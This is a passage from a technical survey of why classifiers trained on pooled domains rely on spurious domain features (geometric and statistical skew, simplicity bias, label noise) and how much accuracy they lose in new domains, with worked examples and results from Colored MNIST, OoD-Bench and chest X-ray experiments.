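A classifier that uses only the lungs needs a weight of 5 to give the faintest case a score of 1, because 5 × 0.2 = 1. A lung weight of 1.67 and a cue weight of 0.67 also work, since the faintest majority case scores 0.33 + 0.67 = 1 and the nearest exception scores 1.67 − 0.67 = 1. These weights have a norm of 1.80 instead of 5. No smaller norm is possible, so this is the maximum-margin classifier. In a new domain where the cue is reversed, the faintest case scores 0.33 − 0.67 = −0.33 and is misclassified. So is every other patient whose lung value is less than 0.4 from zero, even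 though the lungs alone are enough to classify them all correctly.

Nagarajan and colleagues prove that this happens in any easy task with enough skew. Let N_all be the smallest norm with which a classifier using only object features can fit all the training data, and N_min the smallest norm with which it can fit only the exceptions. If the cue is +1 or −1, and leaving out some correction terms, the cue's weight w_cue satisfies

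1 − 2√(N_min/N_all) ≤ w_cue ≤ N_all/N_min − 1

The proof of the lower bound compares two ways of fitting the data:

1. Give the cue a weight of 1. The majority then scores 1 from the cue alone. The exceptions start at −1, so the object features must add 2, which takes a norm of 2N_min. The total norm is √(1 + 4N_min²), or 2.24 in the example, where N_min is 1.
2. Give the cue any smaller weight. The object features must then supply at least 1 − w_cue for every example, which takes a norm of at least (1 − w_cue)N_all.
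3. The maximum-margin classifier has the smallest norm of all, so (1 − w_cue)N_all can't exceed the total in step 1. In the example, (1 − w_cue) × 5 ≤ 2.24, so w_cue is at least 0.55. The true value is 0.67.

The simplified formula above gives a weaker lower bound of 0.11 for the same example, and an upper bound of 4. It is mainly useful for showing what happens at the extremes. As exceptions become rarer, N_min/N_all approaches zero and the lower bound approaches 1, so reversing the cue lowers a score by about 2, enough to turn a correct score of 1 into an error. If exceptions are as common and as hard to fit as the majority, the two norms are nearly equal and the cue's weight must be close to zero.

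The argument assumes that fitting more examples requires a larger norm. Nagarajan and colleagues observed this in handwritten digits and in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They also found that a neural network's weights moved further from their starting values when it had more examples to fit. They don't prove why, but suspect that larger samples include more examples that are rare and difficult.

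Their clearest results come from health data rather than images. A maximum-margin classifier had to separate three lower levels of obesity from three higher ones, using 20 features such as height, weight and habits. The cue was whether a person mainly used public transport, which had almost no correlation with obesity in the original data. They selected a training set in which the cue matched the label for 581 of 591 people. The classifier was then right for 99.5% of test cases where the cue matched and 57.2% where it did not. A classifier trained on the original data was right for every test case. Because this was a maximum-margin classifier, stopping training too early can't explain the failure.

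Experiments on neural networks show similar failures, though they don't separate geometry from other causes as cleanly. In one, researchers added coloured lines to CIFAR-10 images, and the colours matched the class in half of the training images. The network's accuracy fell by at least 10% when this correlation changed. In another, a network learned to tell cats from dogs in 18,000 photographs, all bluish except for about 20 greenish ones. Colour was unrelated to species, but accuracy still fell by at least 20% when every test image was greenish. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the network can detect the animal's shape partly from the difference between the blue and green channels, which changes sign when an image is greenish instead of bluish. The drop in accuracy was smaller when 10% of the training images were greenish.

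A third experiment is closer to a change of scanner. The researchers added a line to one colour channel of every CIFAR-10 image, whatever its class, and brightened the line in testing. Accuracy fell by at least 27%. When they removed the photograph from that channel, leaving only the line, brightening the line did not reduce accuracy. Accuracy therefore fell because the line was mixed with useful image content, which breaks the fifth condition.

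### Statistical skew

The second mechanism is slow training. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. With a suitable loss and perfectly separable data, a linear classifier trained this way approaches the maximum-margin classifier, but can take extremely long to get close. In the four-corner task, the maximum-margin classifier ignores the cue, but Nagarajan and colleagues found that gradient descent still left weight on the cue after long training.

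The cue gains this weight at the start of training. When all the weights are zero, every example has the same loss and so contributes equally to the first step. The object feature is right for every example, so its weight rises at a rate of 1. The cue is right for a fraction p of the examples, so its weight rises at a rate of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is 0.7 when p = 0.85. Later steps could correct this, but by then the classifier fits the data well and the gradients are small.

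For the exponential loss, which is e to the power of minus the score in the right direction, the weights after training time t have exact formulas:

w_obj = ½ [ln(1 + 2pt) + ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)]

w_cue = ½ [ln(1 + 2pt) − ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)]

Time here is roughly the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, the size of each step. At a learning rate of 0.001, t = 100 means 100,000 steps. The formulas give these values for the cue's weight divided by the object's:

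| Training time t | p = 0.60 | p = 0.85 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.146 | 0.582 | 0.964 |
| 100 | 0.044 | 0.199 | 0.656 |
| 10,000 | 0.022 | 0.098 | 0.302 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.015 | 0.064 | 0.188 |

The cue's weight rises throughout training towards ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0.87 for p = 0.85. The ratio of the cue's weight to the object's falls only because the object's weight keeps growing in proportion to ln t. Late in training, halving this ratio requires roughly squaring the training time.

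Nagarajan and colleagues extend the result to every easy task whose training data have no geometric skew. The cue's share of the score, relative to that of the object features, lies between constant multiples of

ln[(1 + p) / (1 + √(p(1 − p)))] / ln t and ln[p / (1 − p)] / ln t

Both are zero when p = 0.5, so a cue that doesn't correlate with the label gains no weight this way.

In the four-corner task, this leftover weight causes no errors if the cue is reversed but no stronger, because the object's weight is always larger. With p = 0.85 and t = 100, the cue would have to be about five times as strong as in training to change a decision. Statistical skew becomes harmful when a new domain makes the cue stronger, or when some objects are so faint that they contribute little to the score.

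To isolate this mechanism in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two versions of each of 30,000 handwritten digits, one with a cue that matched the label and one with a cue that did not. These 60,000 images had neither kind of skew. The researchers then repeated the matching images until they outnumbered the others ten to one, for a total of 330,000 images. Repeating an image adds no new point to separate, so the maximum-margin classifier stays the same. Any additional reliance on the cue must therefore come from the training process.

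The network trained with the duplicates lost more accuracy when the cue changed in strength or direction. A similar experiment with CIFAR-10 had the same outcome. It used 5,000 distinct photographs, with 50,000 images in the balanced set and 455,000 in the skewed one. Even the network trained on the balanced photographs was not fully robust to changes in the cue. The researchers suspect that neural networks also fail for reasons other than these two mechanisms.

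### Simplicity bias

Networks may also use domain features because they tend to learn simple features first and may never learn complex ones. Both kinds of skew can occur when domain and object features are equally simple, but in real images the domain features are often much simpler. A scanner's mark may be a few bright pixels in a fixed place, while an opacity can vary in shape, size and position.

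In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested which features networks use by stacking pairs of images. In one class, a handwritten 0 sat above a photograph of a car, and in the other, a handwritten 1 sat above a photograph of a truck. They trained four standard image networks on 50,000 of these pairs. To see which half a network was using, they replaced one half of each test image with the same half of another image chosen at random.

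Replacing the photograph did not change the networks' predictions, but replacing the digit reduced their accuracy to chance. Yet a network trained only on the photographs told cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy, so the photographs contained useful information that the other networks did not use. The experiment has two limits as a model of a domain cue. The digit matched the class in every training image, so relying on it never caused a training error. It was also more reliable than what the network could learn from the photographs, so using it gave the highest accuracy on the training distribution.

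A second experiment by Shah and colleagues removes both limits. They generated data with one simple feature, which predicted the label with 95% accuracy from a single cut, and many complex features, each of which predicted it perfectly. Each complex feature placed the two classes in seven alternating bands, so a classifier needed six cuts to use it. Networks trained on the complex features alone reached 100% accuracy on test data. Networks trained on all the features reached only about 95%, and their accuracy fell to 50% when the researchers scrambled the simple feature. Trying many settings of the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay didn't help. In this case, the preference for the simple feature lowered accuracy even on the training distribution.

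Shah and colleagues prove that, in a similar task with one simple and one banded feature, a network with one hidden layer soon relies almost entirely on the simple one. A large-margin network would have given the two equal weight, so maximising the margin would have reduced reliance on the simple feature. In geometric skew, by contrast, maximising the margin causes the classifier to use the cue.

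These datasets are semi-synthetic because their designers needed to know exactly which features were simple, as Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. They define simplicity bias rigorously and establish it for networks with one hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) extends the theory to data that no straight boundary can separate. It also repeats the joined-image test with labels taken from the photograph. The networks still relied mainly on the digits, and their OOD accuracy did not rise later in training.

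### Spare capacity and wrong labels

An overparameterised network has more weights than it needs to fit its training data, so it can memorise individual examples by details unrelated to their class. This makes it more likely to rely on domain features, because it can classify most examples by these features and memorise the exceptions.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, studied this in a model with one core feature and one spurious feature. Each equals the label plus random noise, except that in a minority of examples the spurious feature equals the opposite label plus noise. They weighted the loss so that the minority counted as much as the majority. This makes the spurious feature wrong as often as it is right, so with unlimited data the best classifier doesn't use it. Any reliance on it must then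 come from fitting a finite sample, and they found that overparameterisation increases this reliance. The core feature is noisy, so the model doesn't meet Nagarajan and colleagues' first condition, but memorisation can occur even when that condition is met.

Wrong labels in the training data can further reduce the advantage of the object features. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, compared two overparameterised linear classifiers that both fit every training label. One uses the object features and the other the cue, and each memorises whatever its features get wrong. Suppose there are 1,000 examples and the cue matches the true label for 99% of them. If we then flip some labels at random, each classifier must memorise this many examples on average:

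| Labels flipped | Using object features | Using the cue | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 10% | 100 | 108 | 8 |
| 25% | 250 | 255 | 5 |

The difference is n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η), where n is the number of examples, γ is how often the cue matches the true label, and η is the share of flipped labels. It shrinks as η grows because some flipped labels match the cue where the true label did not.

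Qiao and Low's theorem weighs this difference against how hard each feature is to use. If the squared norm needed for the object features exceeds that needed for the cue by at least

n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η)C

where C is the average cost of memorising one example, then with high probability the cue-based classifier has the smaller total norm. Gradient descent favours small norms, so it will tend towards the cue. A stronger correlation or more wrong labels make this easier, while more data make it harder, because the cue-based classifier then has more exceptions to memorise.

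In a simulation with these values of n and γ and 3,000 irrelevant features, a classifier trained on clean labels was almost perfect on the exceptions in new data. As Qiao and Low flipped more labels, its error rose much faster on the exceptions than on the majority. In this task, a 99% correlation therefore caused serious failure only after they added wrong labels. Training on more examples reduced the errors.

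Qiao and Low note that missing information can have the same effect as randomly flipped labels. If disease is invisible on some X-rays, a classifier can't distinguish their correct labels from wrong ones, so these X-rays also reduce the advantage of the object features.

The evidence from photographs is less clear. Waterbirds is a dataset in which water birds mostly appear against water and land birds against land. In one version, flipping 10% of the training labels lowered the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training from 81.5% to 64.6%. The worst group is the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy. In a dataset of celebrity portraits, where the task is to recognise blond hair and few of the blond people are men, worst-group accuracy fell from 71.7% to 65.4%. But training methods designed to resist spurious features also lost accuracy, and none was consistently better.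 The wrong labels may therefore have made learning harder in general rather than increasing reliance on the background.

### Which features does training learn first?

A network that relies on the cue may still have learned something about the object. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2023) analyses a small image network trained on pooled data with one invariant and one spurious feature. The invariant feature points to the correct label with the same probability in every domain, while the spurious feature's probability varies between domains. In one setting, the invariant feature is right 75% of the time, and the spurious one is right 90% of the time in one training domain and 80% in the other.

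The main theorem proves that ordinary training of a simplified network with linear units learns both features. If the spurious feature is on average more reliable in the training domains, the network learns it faster at every step. The first step shows why. The spurious feature is right 85% of the time on average, so it starts with a push of 2 × 0.85 − 1 = 0.7, compared with 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5 for the invariant feature. This is the same calculation as in statistical skew. In the four-corner task, however, the object feature is always right and gets the larger push, so the network learns it faster, though it still puts some weight on the cue.

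This would explain why retraining only a network's last layer on balanced data can greatly improve its OOD accuracy. The earlier layers already encode the object features, but the last layer gives them too little weight.

Shah and colleagues' networks, by contrast, seemed to ignore the complex features completely. The difference comes partly from the data. The two features in the analysis by Chen, Huang and colleagues are equally simple, so which one the network learns faster depends only on their correlations with the label. In the banded data, the network used the simple feature even though it was less reliable. The tests also measured different things. Replacing half of an image shows whether that half affects the network's output, but an earlier layer could encode it even if the output doesn't change. In Shah and colleagues' theorem, though, the weights on the complex feature hardly move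 from their random starting values, so a new last layer would have little to use.

### Where the explanations make different predictions

Repeating the exceptions in the training data can remove statistical skew but not geometric skew. If the repeated exceptions balance the majority, the first step of gradient descent no longer favours the cue. But copies don't change which examples lie nearest the boundary. In the invented example with a lung weight of 1.67, the maximum-margin classifier would be the same after a thousand copies of every exception. Nagarajan's slides on the paper therefore recommend both repeating the exceptions and changing the scores used in training so that the majority and the exceptions are about equally hard to fit. Collecting new exceptions can reduce both kinds of skew, especially if they include faint cases.

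Longer training should slowly reduce the cue's influence under statistical skew, but under geometric skew it leads towards a classifier that uses the cue. OOD accuracy stayed flat in the 2024 joined-image experiment, which fits simplicity bias better than statistical skew, although an improvement as slow as the one in the table above would be hard to detect in a training run of normal length. Longer training can also be harmful when some labels are wrong. Qiao and Low trained a network in the ordinary way for 20,000 steps on coloured digits with 25% of the labels flipped, and it memorised the wrong labels.

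Most of these results come from linear models or from networks trained from random weights, so they don't show how strong each mechanism is in a large pretrained model. Qiao and Low started from a network pretrained on a large photograph collection and found that it memorised fewer of the wrong labels in Waterbirds, even when the correlation with the background was above 95%. They suggest that better initial features and shorter training give the network less opportunity to memorise them.

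Qiao and Low also question whether domain features in real datasets are always simpler to learn than object features. In the celebrity portraits, for instance, a person's gender (the domain feature) may be harder to recognise than blond hair (the object feature). When the training data contain many domains, each with its own misleading cue, learning all the cues could be harder than learning the object features. They therefore hypothesise, but don't test, that adding domains will often push even ordinary training towards the object features.

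## How much accuracy is lost in a new domain, and what decides the amount?

A classifier that relies on a domain-dependent feature may still do well in a new domain. How much accuracy it loses depends mainly on how much weight it learned to give that feature and on how the feature relates to the label in the new domain. The loss can be calculated exactly for an invented model with one domain-dependent feature and one domain-invariant feature.

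### A model with two features

The label y is +1 (ill) or −1 (healthy), with equal probability. The object feature x_c and the domain feature x_a both depend on the label:

x_c = y × 1 + noise, and x_a = y × m + noise

The two noise terms are independent and normal, with mean 0 and variance 1. At every hospital, x_c averages 1 in ill patients and −1 in healthy ones. Each domain has its own m, which measures how strongly the domain feature is associated with the label there. At m = 2 the domain feature separates the classes better than the object feature does, at m = 0 it is useless, and at m = −2 it is as informative as at m = 2, but its association with the label is reversed.

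A linear classifier computes the score w_c x_c + w_a x_a and predicts "ill" if the score is positive. The prediction is correct when the score multiplied by y is positive. This product has a normal distribution with mean w_c + w_a m and standard deviation ‖w‖ = √(w_c² + w_a²), so

accuracy = Φ((w_c + w_a m) / ‖w‖)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z.

Suppose all the training data come from domains with m = 2. The fraction in the formula is largest when the weights are proportional to the class means (1, 2), so with unlimited data the best classifier gives the domain feature twice the weight of the object feature. Its accuracy in a new domain is Φ((1 + 2m)/√5), whereas a classifier that uses only the object feature has an accuracy of Φ(1) in every domain.

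| m in the new domain | Both features, trained at m = 2 | Object feature alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 84.1% |
| 1 | 91.0% | 84.1% |
| 0.62 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0 | 67.3% | 84.1% |
| −2 | 9.0% | 84.1% |

Using the domain feature and ignoring it give equal accuracy when (1 + 2m)/√5 = 1, so m = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.62. The feature does harm only if its link to the label weakens below this value, which is less than a third of its strength in training. At m = 1, the generalisation gap is 7.7 percentage points, but a classifier that ignored the domain feature would be 6.9 points less accurate in the new domain. A gap alone is therefore not evidence that the classifier should have ignored the domain feature.

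At m = 0 the gap is 31.4 points. Of these, 14.6 are the advantage that the domain feature x_a gave in training. No classifier could keep that advantage, because the best possible accuracy is 84.1% when x_a is pure noise. The classifier loses the other 16.8 points because it gives that noise twice the weight of its only useful feature.

If the classifier is trained at another strength m₀, its weights are proportional to (1, m₀) and the break-even point is (√(1 + m₀²) − 1)/m₀.

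| Strength in training, m₀ | ID accuracy | Break-even m | Accuracy at m = 0 | Accuracy at m = −m₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.8% | 0.24 | 81.4% | 74.9% |
| 1 | 92.1% | 0.41 | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 98.7% | 0.62 | 67.3% | 9.0% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 0.78 | 59.6% | 0.01% |

When a weak domain feature becomes useless, it lowers accuracy by less than 3 points compared with using the object feature alone. A strong one can lose a larger share of its strength before it does any harm, but then it lowers accuracy far more. The last row is an example of a general result proved in *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (2022): the classifier with the lowest possible training risk can be nearly perfect on the training distribution and fail on another. A similar threshold appears in a theorem about linear regression in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated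 on Real-world Datasets* (2022). The theorem describes how adding one spurious feature affects the error on the training distribution and on a new one, and it assumes that the feature changes by more than a certain amount between the two.

Pooling training domains helps somewhat if m differs between them. Suppose half the data come from a domain with m = 3 and half from one with m = 1. The average m is still 2, but the difference between domains adds 1 to the variance of x_a within each class. Least squares weights each of these features by its mean divided by its variance, so the weights are now proportional to (1, 1) instead of (1, 2). Accuracy rises from 67.3% to 76.0% at m = 0, and from 9.0% to 24.0% at m = −2. However, the classifier still uses the domain feature, and if m is 2 in both training domains, pooling them doesn't change the weights or the accuracy.

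### Correlation shift and diversity shift

A new domain can also reduce accuracy without weakening the link between the feature and the label. Suppose a new scanner adds 10 to x_a for every patient, while m remains 2. Ill patients now average 12 on x_a and healthy ones 8, compared with 2 and −2 in training. The feature separates the two groups as well as before, but the classifier labels almost everyone ill, so its accuracy is 50%. Smaller offsets reduce accuracy less. An offset of b changes the fraction in the formula to (5 + 2b)/√5 for ill patients and (5 − 2b)/√5 for healthy ones, and the average accuracy stays above 84.1% until b reaches about 2.

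Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, introduced separate measures for these two kinds of change. Correlation shift is a change in how a feature goes with the label, like the change in m. Diversity shift is the appearance of feature values that occur in only one of the two datasets, like the new scanner's values. Let p be the training distribution and q the test distribution. They set aside the features that determine the label and divide the values z of all other features into a set S, which contains values found in only one distribution, and a set T, which contains values found in both. The definitions are

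diversity shift = ½ × the integral over S of |p(z) − q(z)|

correlation shift = ½ × the integral over T of √(p(z) q(z)) × the sum over y of |p(y | z) − q(y | z)|

Both shifts lie between 0 and 1. The square root reduces the contribution of values that are rare in either distribution. If all training images come from one type of scanner and half the test images come from a new type, S contains only the new type, and the diversity shift is ½ × ½ = 0.25. If there are two equally common colours and two equally common classes, and colour agrees with the class in 90% of training images and 10% of test images, the sum over y is 0.8 + 0.8 for each colour, and the correlation shift is 0.8.

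In real images, nobody can list the values of z, so Ye, Li and colleagues estimate them. They train a network to tell from an image and its label whether the pair came from the training or the test set, which forces it to find features whose relation to the label differs between the two. They then estimate how common each combination of these features is in each set, and assign combinations with almost no probability in one of the sets to S. They sample all classes equally often, so that a difference in prevalence doesn't count as a shift. Their estimates for seven datasets are below, with the accuracy of ordinary pooled training on the test domains:

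| Dataset | What differs in the test domain | Diversity shift | Correlation shift | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terra Incognita | Location of the wildlife camera | 0.92 | 0.00 | 42.6% |
| PACS | Photograph, painting, cartoon or sketch | 0.81 | 0.00 | 81.5% |
| Office-Home | Style of the picture | 0.17 | 0.00 | 63.3% |
| Colored MNIST | Link between colour and digit | 0.00 | 0.55 | 29.9% |
| CelebA | Link between gender and hair colour | 0.02 | 0.29 | 87.2% |
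| NICO | Link between background and animal or vehicle | 0.11 | 0.24 | 72.1% |
| ImageNet-V2 | A new collection of similar photographs | 0.01 | 0.49 | 32.4% |

Most of the datasets show almost only one kind of shift. ImageNet-V2 is the most surprising, because its estimated correlation shift is large even though people can hardly distinguish its photographs from those in the original ImageNet.

The estimates are reliable for simple features. In a test on coloured digits, Ye, Li and colleagues kept the share of images with a given colour link at 0.1 in training and set it to 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 in testing. The formula gives correlation shifts of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0 for colour alone, and their estimates were 0.67, 0.48, 0.34, 0.18 and 0.00. When they made the test digits blue, the estimated diversity shift rose from zero to 0.93.

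These shifts are harder to estimate in photographs. In NICO, the background agrees with the class in about 96% of training images and 10% of test images. By the same formula, background alone gives a correlation shift of 0.86, but the estimate is 0.24. For the lymph-node slides of Camelyon17, the estimated diversity shift is 1.07, above the theoretical maximum, with an error of 0.80. The method also assumes that the values of the label-determining features occur in both datasets. If a new camera photographs animals in poses that are absent from the training data, the estimated diversity shift may include this difference between the animals themselves.

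Ye, Li and colleagues point out that the size of a shift does not predict how much accuracy a classifier will lose. Pooled training reached 94.7% accuracy on the Camelyon17 slides and 42.6% on the Terra Incognita wildlife photographs, although both datasets have an estimated diversity shift close to 1. This is partly because the slides have two classes and the photographs have ten, but the formulas for shift also don't include how much weight a classifier gives to the features that changed.

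Other researchers divide shifts in similar ways. Covariate shift is a change in how common different inputs are, while the label for a given input stays the same. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes diversity shift as a generalisation of covariate shift. *NICO++* (2023) compares nine datasets by their covariate shift and their concept shift, which is a change in the label for a given input. By these measures, its own collection of photographs has the most covariate shift and the least concept shift.

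### Colored MNIST

The best-known experiment on pure correlation shift uses handwritten digits. In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues gave the digits 0–4 one label and 5–9 the other, then flipped a random 25% of the labels. They coloured each image red or green so that the colour matched the final label in 80% of cases in one training domain, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test domain. A classifier that recognises every digit correctly and ignores colour is therefore right 75% of the time in all three domains.

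In the pooled training data, colour is right 85% of the time, so the most accurate rule follows colour whenever it disagrees with the digit. In other words, it ignores the digit, and scores 85% in training and 10% in the test domain. The results were:

| Classifier | Training domains | Test domain |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training (ERM) | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Pooled training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
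| Best possible rule that ignores colour | 75% | 75% |

IRM, the method the paper introduces, looks for features that support the same best classifier in every training domain. Pooled training lost 70.3 points, while the network that saw grey images lost only 0.5. Since the digits and the label noise are the same in all three domains, colour accounts for almost all of the gap. The pooled network's training accuracy of 87.4% is higher than any rule could score on new images from the training domains, so the network must also have memorised some of the wrong labels.

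A rule that follows colour is right as often as colour agrees with the label, so it does better than a rule that follows the digit only while agreement stays above 75%. Agreement averages 85% in training, so a drop of 10 points would remove the benefit. In the test domain it drops by 75 points, an amount chosen to make the failure obvious.

When Ye, Li and colleagues repeated the experiment, pooled training scored 29.9% and IRM scored 60.2%. They chose the training settings that gave the highest accuracy on data from the test domain, which isn't possible for a classifier that has to work at an unseen hospital.

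A similar reversal lowers accuracy much less in NICO, where pooled training scored 72.1% even though the background pointed to the wrong class in 90% of test images. A network that used only the background would have scored 10%. One likely reason is that animals look very different from vehicles and the labels are not deliberately noisy, so the object features are much more informative than the digits in Colored MNIST. In CelebA, the link between gender and hair colour disappears in the test data instead of reversing, and pooled training scored 87.2%. IRM had no clear advantage on either dataset, scoring 73.3% on NICO and 85.4% on CelebA.

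### Can the training domains show how much accuracy will be lost?

In Colored MNIST, colour agrees with the label in 80% of cases in one training domain and 90% in the other. This difference is the only hint in the training data that colour is unreliable. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, describe a version without it, in which every training image of one class has a red background, every training image of the other has a blue one, and all other domains have the colours reversed. Nothing in that training data indicates whether the task is to recognise digits or colours.

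To make this precise, they define the variation of a feature as the largest difference between its distributions in any two domains, comparing only inputs of the same class. An expansion function s then limits how much larger the variation can be over all domains than over the training domains, for features that are informative about the label. If the last step of the classifier is linear, they prove that

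gap ≤ constant × s(variation of the classifier's features in the training domains)

Here the gap is the loss in the worst of all domains minus the loss in the worst training domain. Ye, Xie and colleagues also construct problems in which the gap is at least a constant multiple of the quantity in the bound, so the bound can't be improved much in general. The function s must be zero at zero, so a feature that doesn't vary across the training domains must not vary across any others. The red and blue backgrounds break this condition, and the researchers call such a problem unlearnable. In practice, s is hard to determine because it describes domains that nobody has sampled, so the formula shows what the loss depends on but doesn't give a figure for a particular new hospital.

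*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) gives an example in which training error is a poor guide for choosing features. Ten binary variables determine a label, which is then flipped at random in 20% of cases. In the training domains, a variable W nearly always shows whether the label was flipped, but in the new domain W is random. Another variable, Z, is caused by the label and usually has the same value.

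| What the classifier uses | Error in training domain 1 | Error in training domain 2 | Error in the new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| The ten causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z only | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The first classifier has the lowest training error but fails in the new domain. The second uses only causes of the label, so its accuracy is stable but much lower than it could be. Z does not cause the label, but using it gives the best result in the new domain because the process that produces Z stays the same. The accuracy lost by relying on a feature therefore depends on whether the process that produces it changes, which can't be inferred from the feature's training accuracy or from whether it causes the label.

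Jalaldoust and colleagues show that even a correct causal diagram and unlimited training data often don't determine the error in the new domain. Several versions of the new domain can fit everything known, and the same classifier may have a different error in each. Their method calculates the worst error among these versions, which gives an upper bound on the loss of accuracy, so the actual loss may be smaller.

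### The shifted chest X-rays

In the chest X-ray experiment of Mahajan and colleagues, accuracy fell from about 80% to 55.1% on RSNA. This experiment is closer to practice because it adds one artificial cue to image collections that already differ. They shifted only the healthy training images down, so a network that relied entirely on position would have classified every RSNA image as pneumonia.

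This one change produces both kinds of shift. If half the images show pneumonia, the OoD-Bench formulas give a correlation shift of about 0.35 for vertical position, because the normal position no longer indicates illness. They also give a diversity shift of 0.25, because the lowered position doesn't occur in the test data.

Mahajan and colleagues repeated the experiment with each collection in turn as the new domain:

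| Method | RSNA | CheXpert | NIH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 55.1% | 60.9% | 53.4% |
| IRM | 57.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |
| CSD | 58.6% | 64.4% | 54.7% |
| MatchDG | 58.2% | 59.0% | 53.2% |
| MDGHybrid | 64.3% | 60.6% | 57.6% |
| Pooled training on the new domain itself | 73.8% | 66.5% | 59.9% |

"Domain Generalization using Causal Matching" introduces MatchDG and MDGHybrid, which encourage a network to represent similar objects from different domains in the same way. MDGHybrid also uses altered copies of each image. CSD is an earlier method that separates shared from domain-specific weights.

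On RSNA, MDGHybrid recovered 9.2 points of the 18.7-point gap between pooled training and a network trained on RSNA itself. On CheXpert, both matching methods scored below pooled training, MatchDG by 1.9 points and MDGHybrid by 0.3, while CSD scored 3.5 points above it. Mahajan and colleagues suspect that the variety of images in the training collections explains the difference, but they did not test this.

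The losses also differ in size. Pooled training was 18.7 points less accurate than training on the new domain for RSNA, but only 5.6 points less accurate for CheXpert and 6.5 for NIH. One reason may be that CheXpert and NIH were harder to classify. Even a network trained on NIH reached only 59.9%, less than 10 points above guessing, so a misleading cue had little accuracy to remove.

The main results don't include a network trained on the same collections without the artificial movement, so they can't show how many of the 18.7 points come from the movement. Some probably come from real differences in scanners, patients and labels.

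### The gap that remains without spurious correlations

Spurious correlations may not cause all the accuracy lost in a new domain. In *Evaluating the Impact of Geometric and Statistical Skews on Out-of-Distribution Generalization Performance*, Lynch, Kaddour and Silva (2022) tested the suggestion that the loss comes from spurious correlations, which arise through the two skews described by Nagarajan and colleagues, and that careful augmentation and class balancing can fix it. They built a dataset without any source of spurious correlation that they could think of between interpretable factors, meaning properties that a person can name. Classifiers trained on it were still less accurate out of distribution than in distribution.

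This short workshop paper covers only correlations between interpretable factors, so a network could still have used a pattern in the pixels that nobody thought to balance. But the result is a reason not to attribute a whole gap to spurious correlations just because the dataset contains some. Such correlations can still be very harmful. The same group later built a benchmark of about 152,000 images with controlled spurious correlations, and *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading methods for protecting the worst-affected groups struggle with it.

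The remaining gap may still come partly from domain features, because a feature can reduce accuracy without ever correlating with the label. Rotated MNIST shows this clearly, because angle gives no information about the class there. Mahajan and colleagues tested networks on digits at 0° and 90°, and did the same with pictures of clothing:

| Training angles | Digits | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| 15°, 30°, 45°, 60°, 75° | 93.0% | 77.9% |
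| 30°, 45°, 60° | 76.2% | 36.1% |
| 30°, 45° | 59.7% | 26.1% |

Accuracy fell sharply as the test angles moved further outside the training range, although fewer training domains also meant less variety to learn from. The network's features for recognising a 4 or a shoe depended on angle, even though angle and class were uncorrelated in the training data. When the researchers trained the network with information about which images showed the same object, accuracy with two training angles rose to 80.4% for digits and 41.8% for clothing. Part of the loss was therefore avoidable, but not by removing correlations between angle and class.

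Other parts of an accuracy gap would occur even if the classifier used only object features. For example, a new hospital may have patients whose disease is harder to see, or radiologists who define pneumonia differently.

A comparison with such a classifier separates these parts. Let f be the ordinary classifier and g one that uses only object features. Then the gap of f is the sum of three differences:

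gap = [ID(f) − ID(g)] + [ID(g) − OOD(g)] + [OOD(g) − OOD(f)]

The first difference is the advantage over g that domain features give f in the training domains, and the second is the accuracy that g itself loses in the new domain. Only the third measures harm from the domain features. It is g's accuracy minus f's in the new domain, so it is negative if those features still help there. For Colored MNIST, with the grey-image network as g, the three differences are 13.9, 0.5 and 55.9 points. In the Gaussian model at m = 0, they are 14.6, 0 and 16.8 points.

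We seldom have a g for real images, because nobody knows how to remove every domain feature and keep the rest. For RSNA, the network trained on RSNA itself can serve as a rough substitute, which puts the harm at 18.7 of the 25.7 points, though that network may use features peculiar to RSNA. MDGHybrid's improvement of 9.2 points is a more cautious estimate of the avoidable loss. By these figures, domain features account for between a third and three quarters of the gap in an experiment that deliberately added a misleading domain feature. The share could be much smaller where nobody has added such a feature, and Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, question whether popular benchmarks contain a harmful shift at all.

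But a small average gap can hide a large loss for some inputs. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) finds large, coherent subsets of OOD test data in which models with higher ID accuracy have lower OOD accuracy, a pattern that the average hides. For example, suppose that in the Gaussian model m is 2 for 90% of the patients at a new hospital and −2 for the other 10%. The classifier trained at m = 2 has an average accuracy of 89.8%, compared with 84.1% for the object feature alone, but it is right for only 9.0% of the smaller group.

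## What happens when data from real hospitals, laboratories and cameras are pooled?

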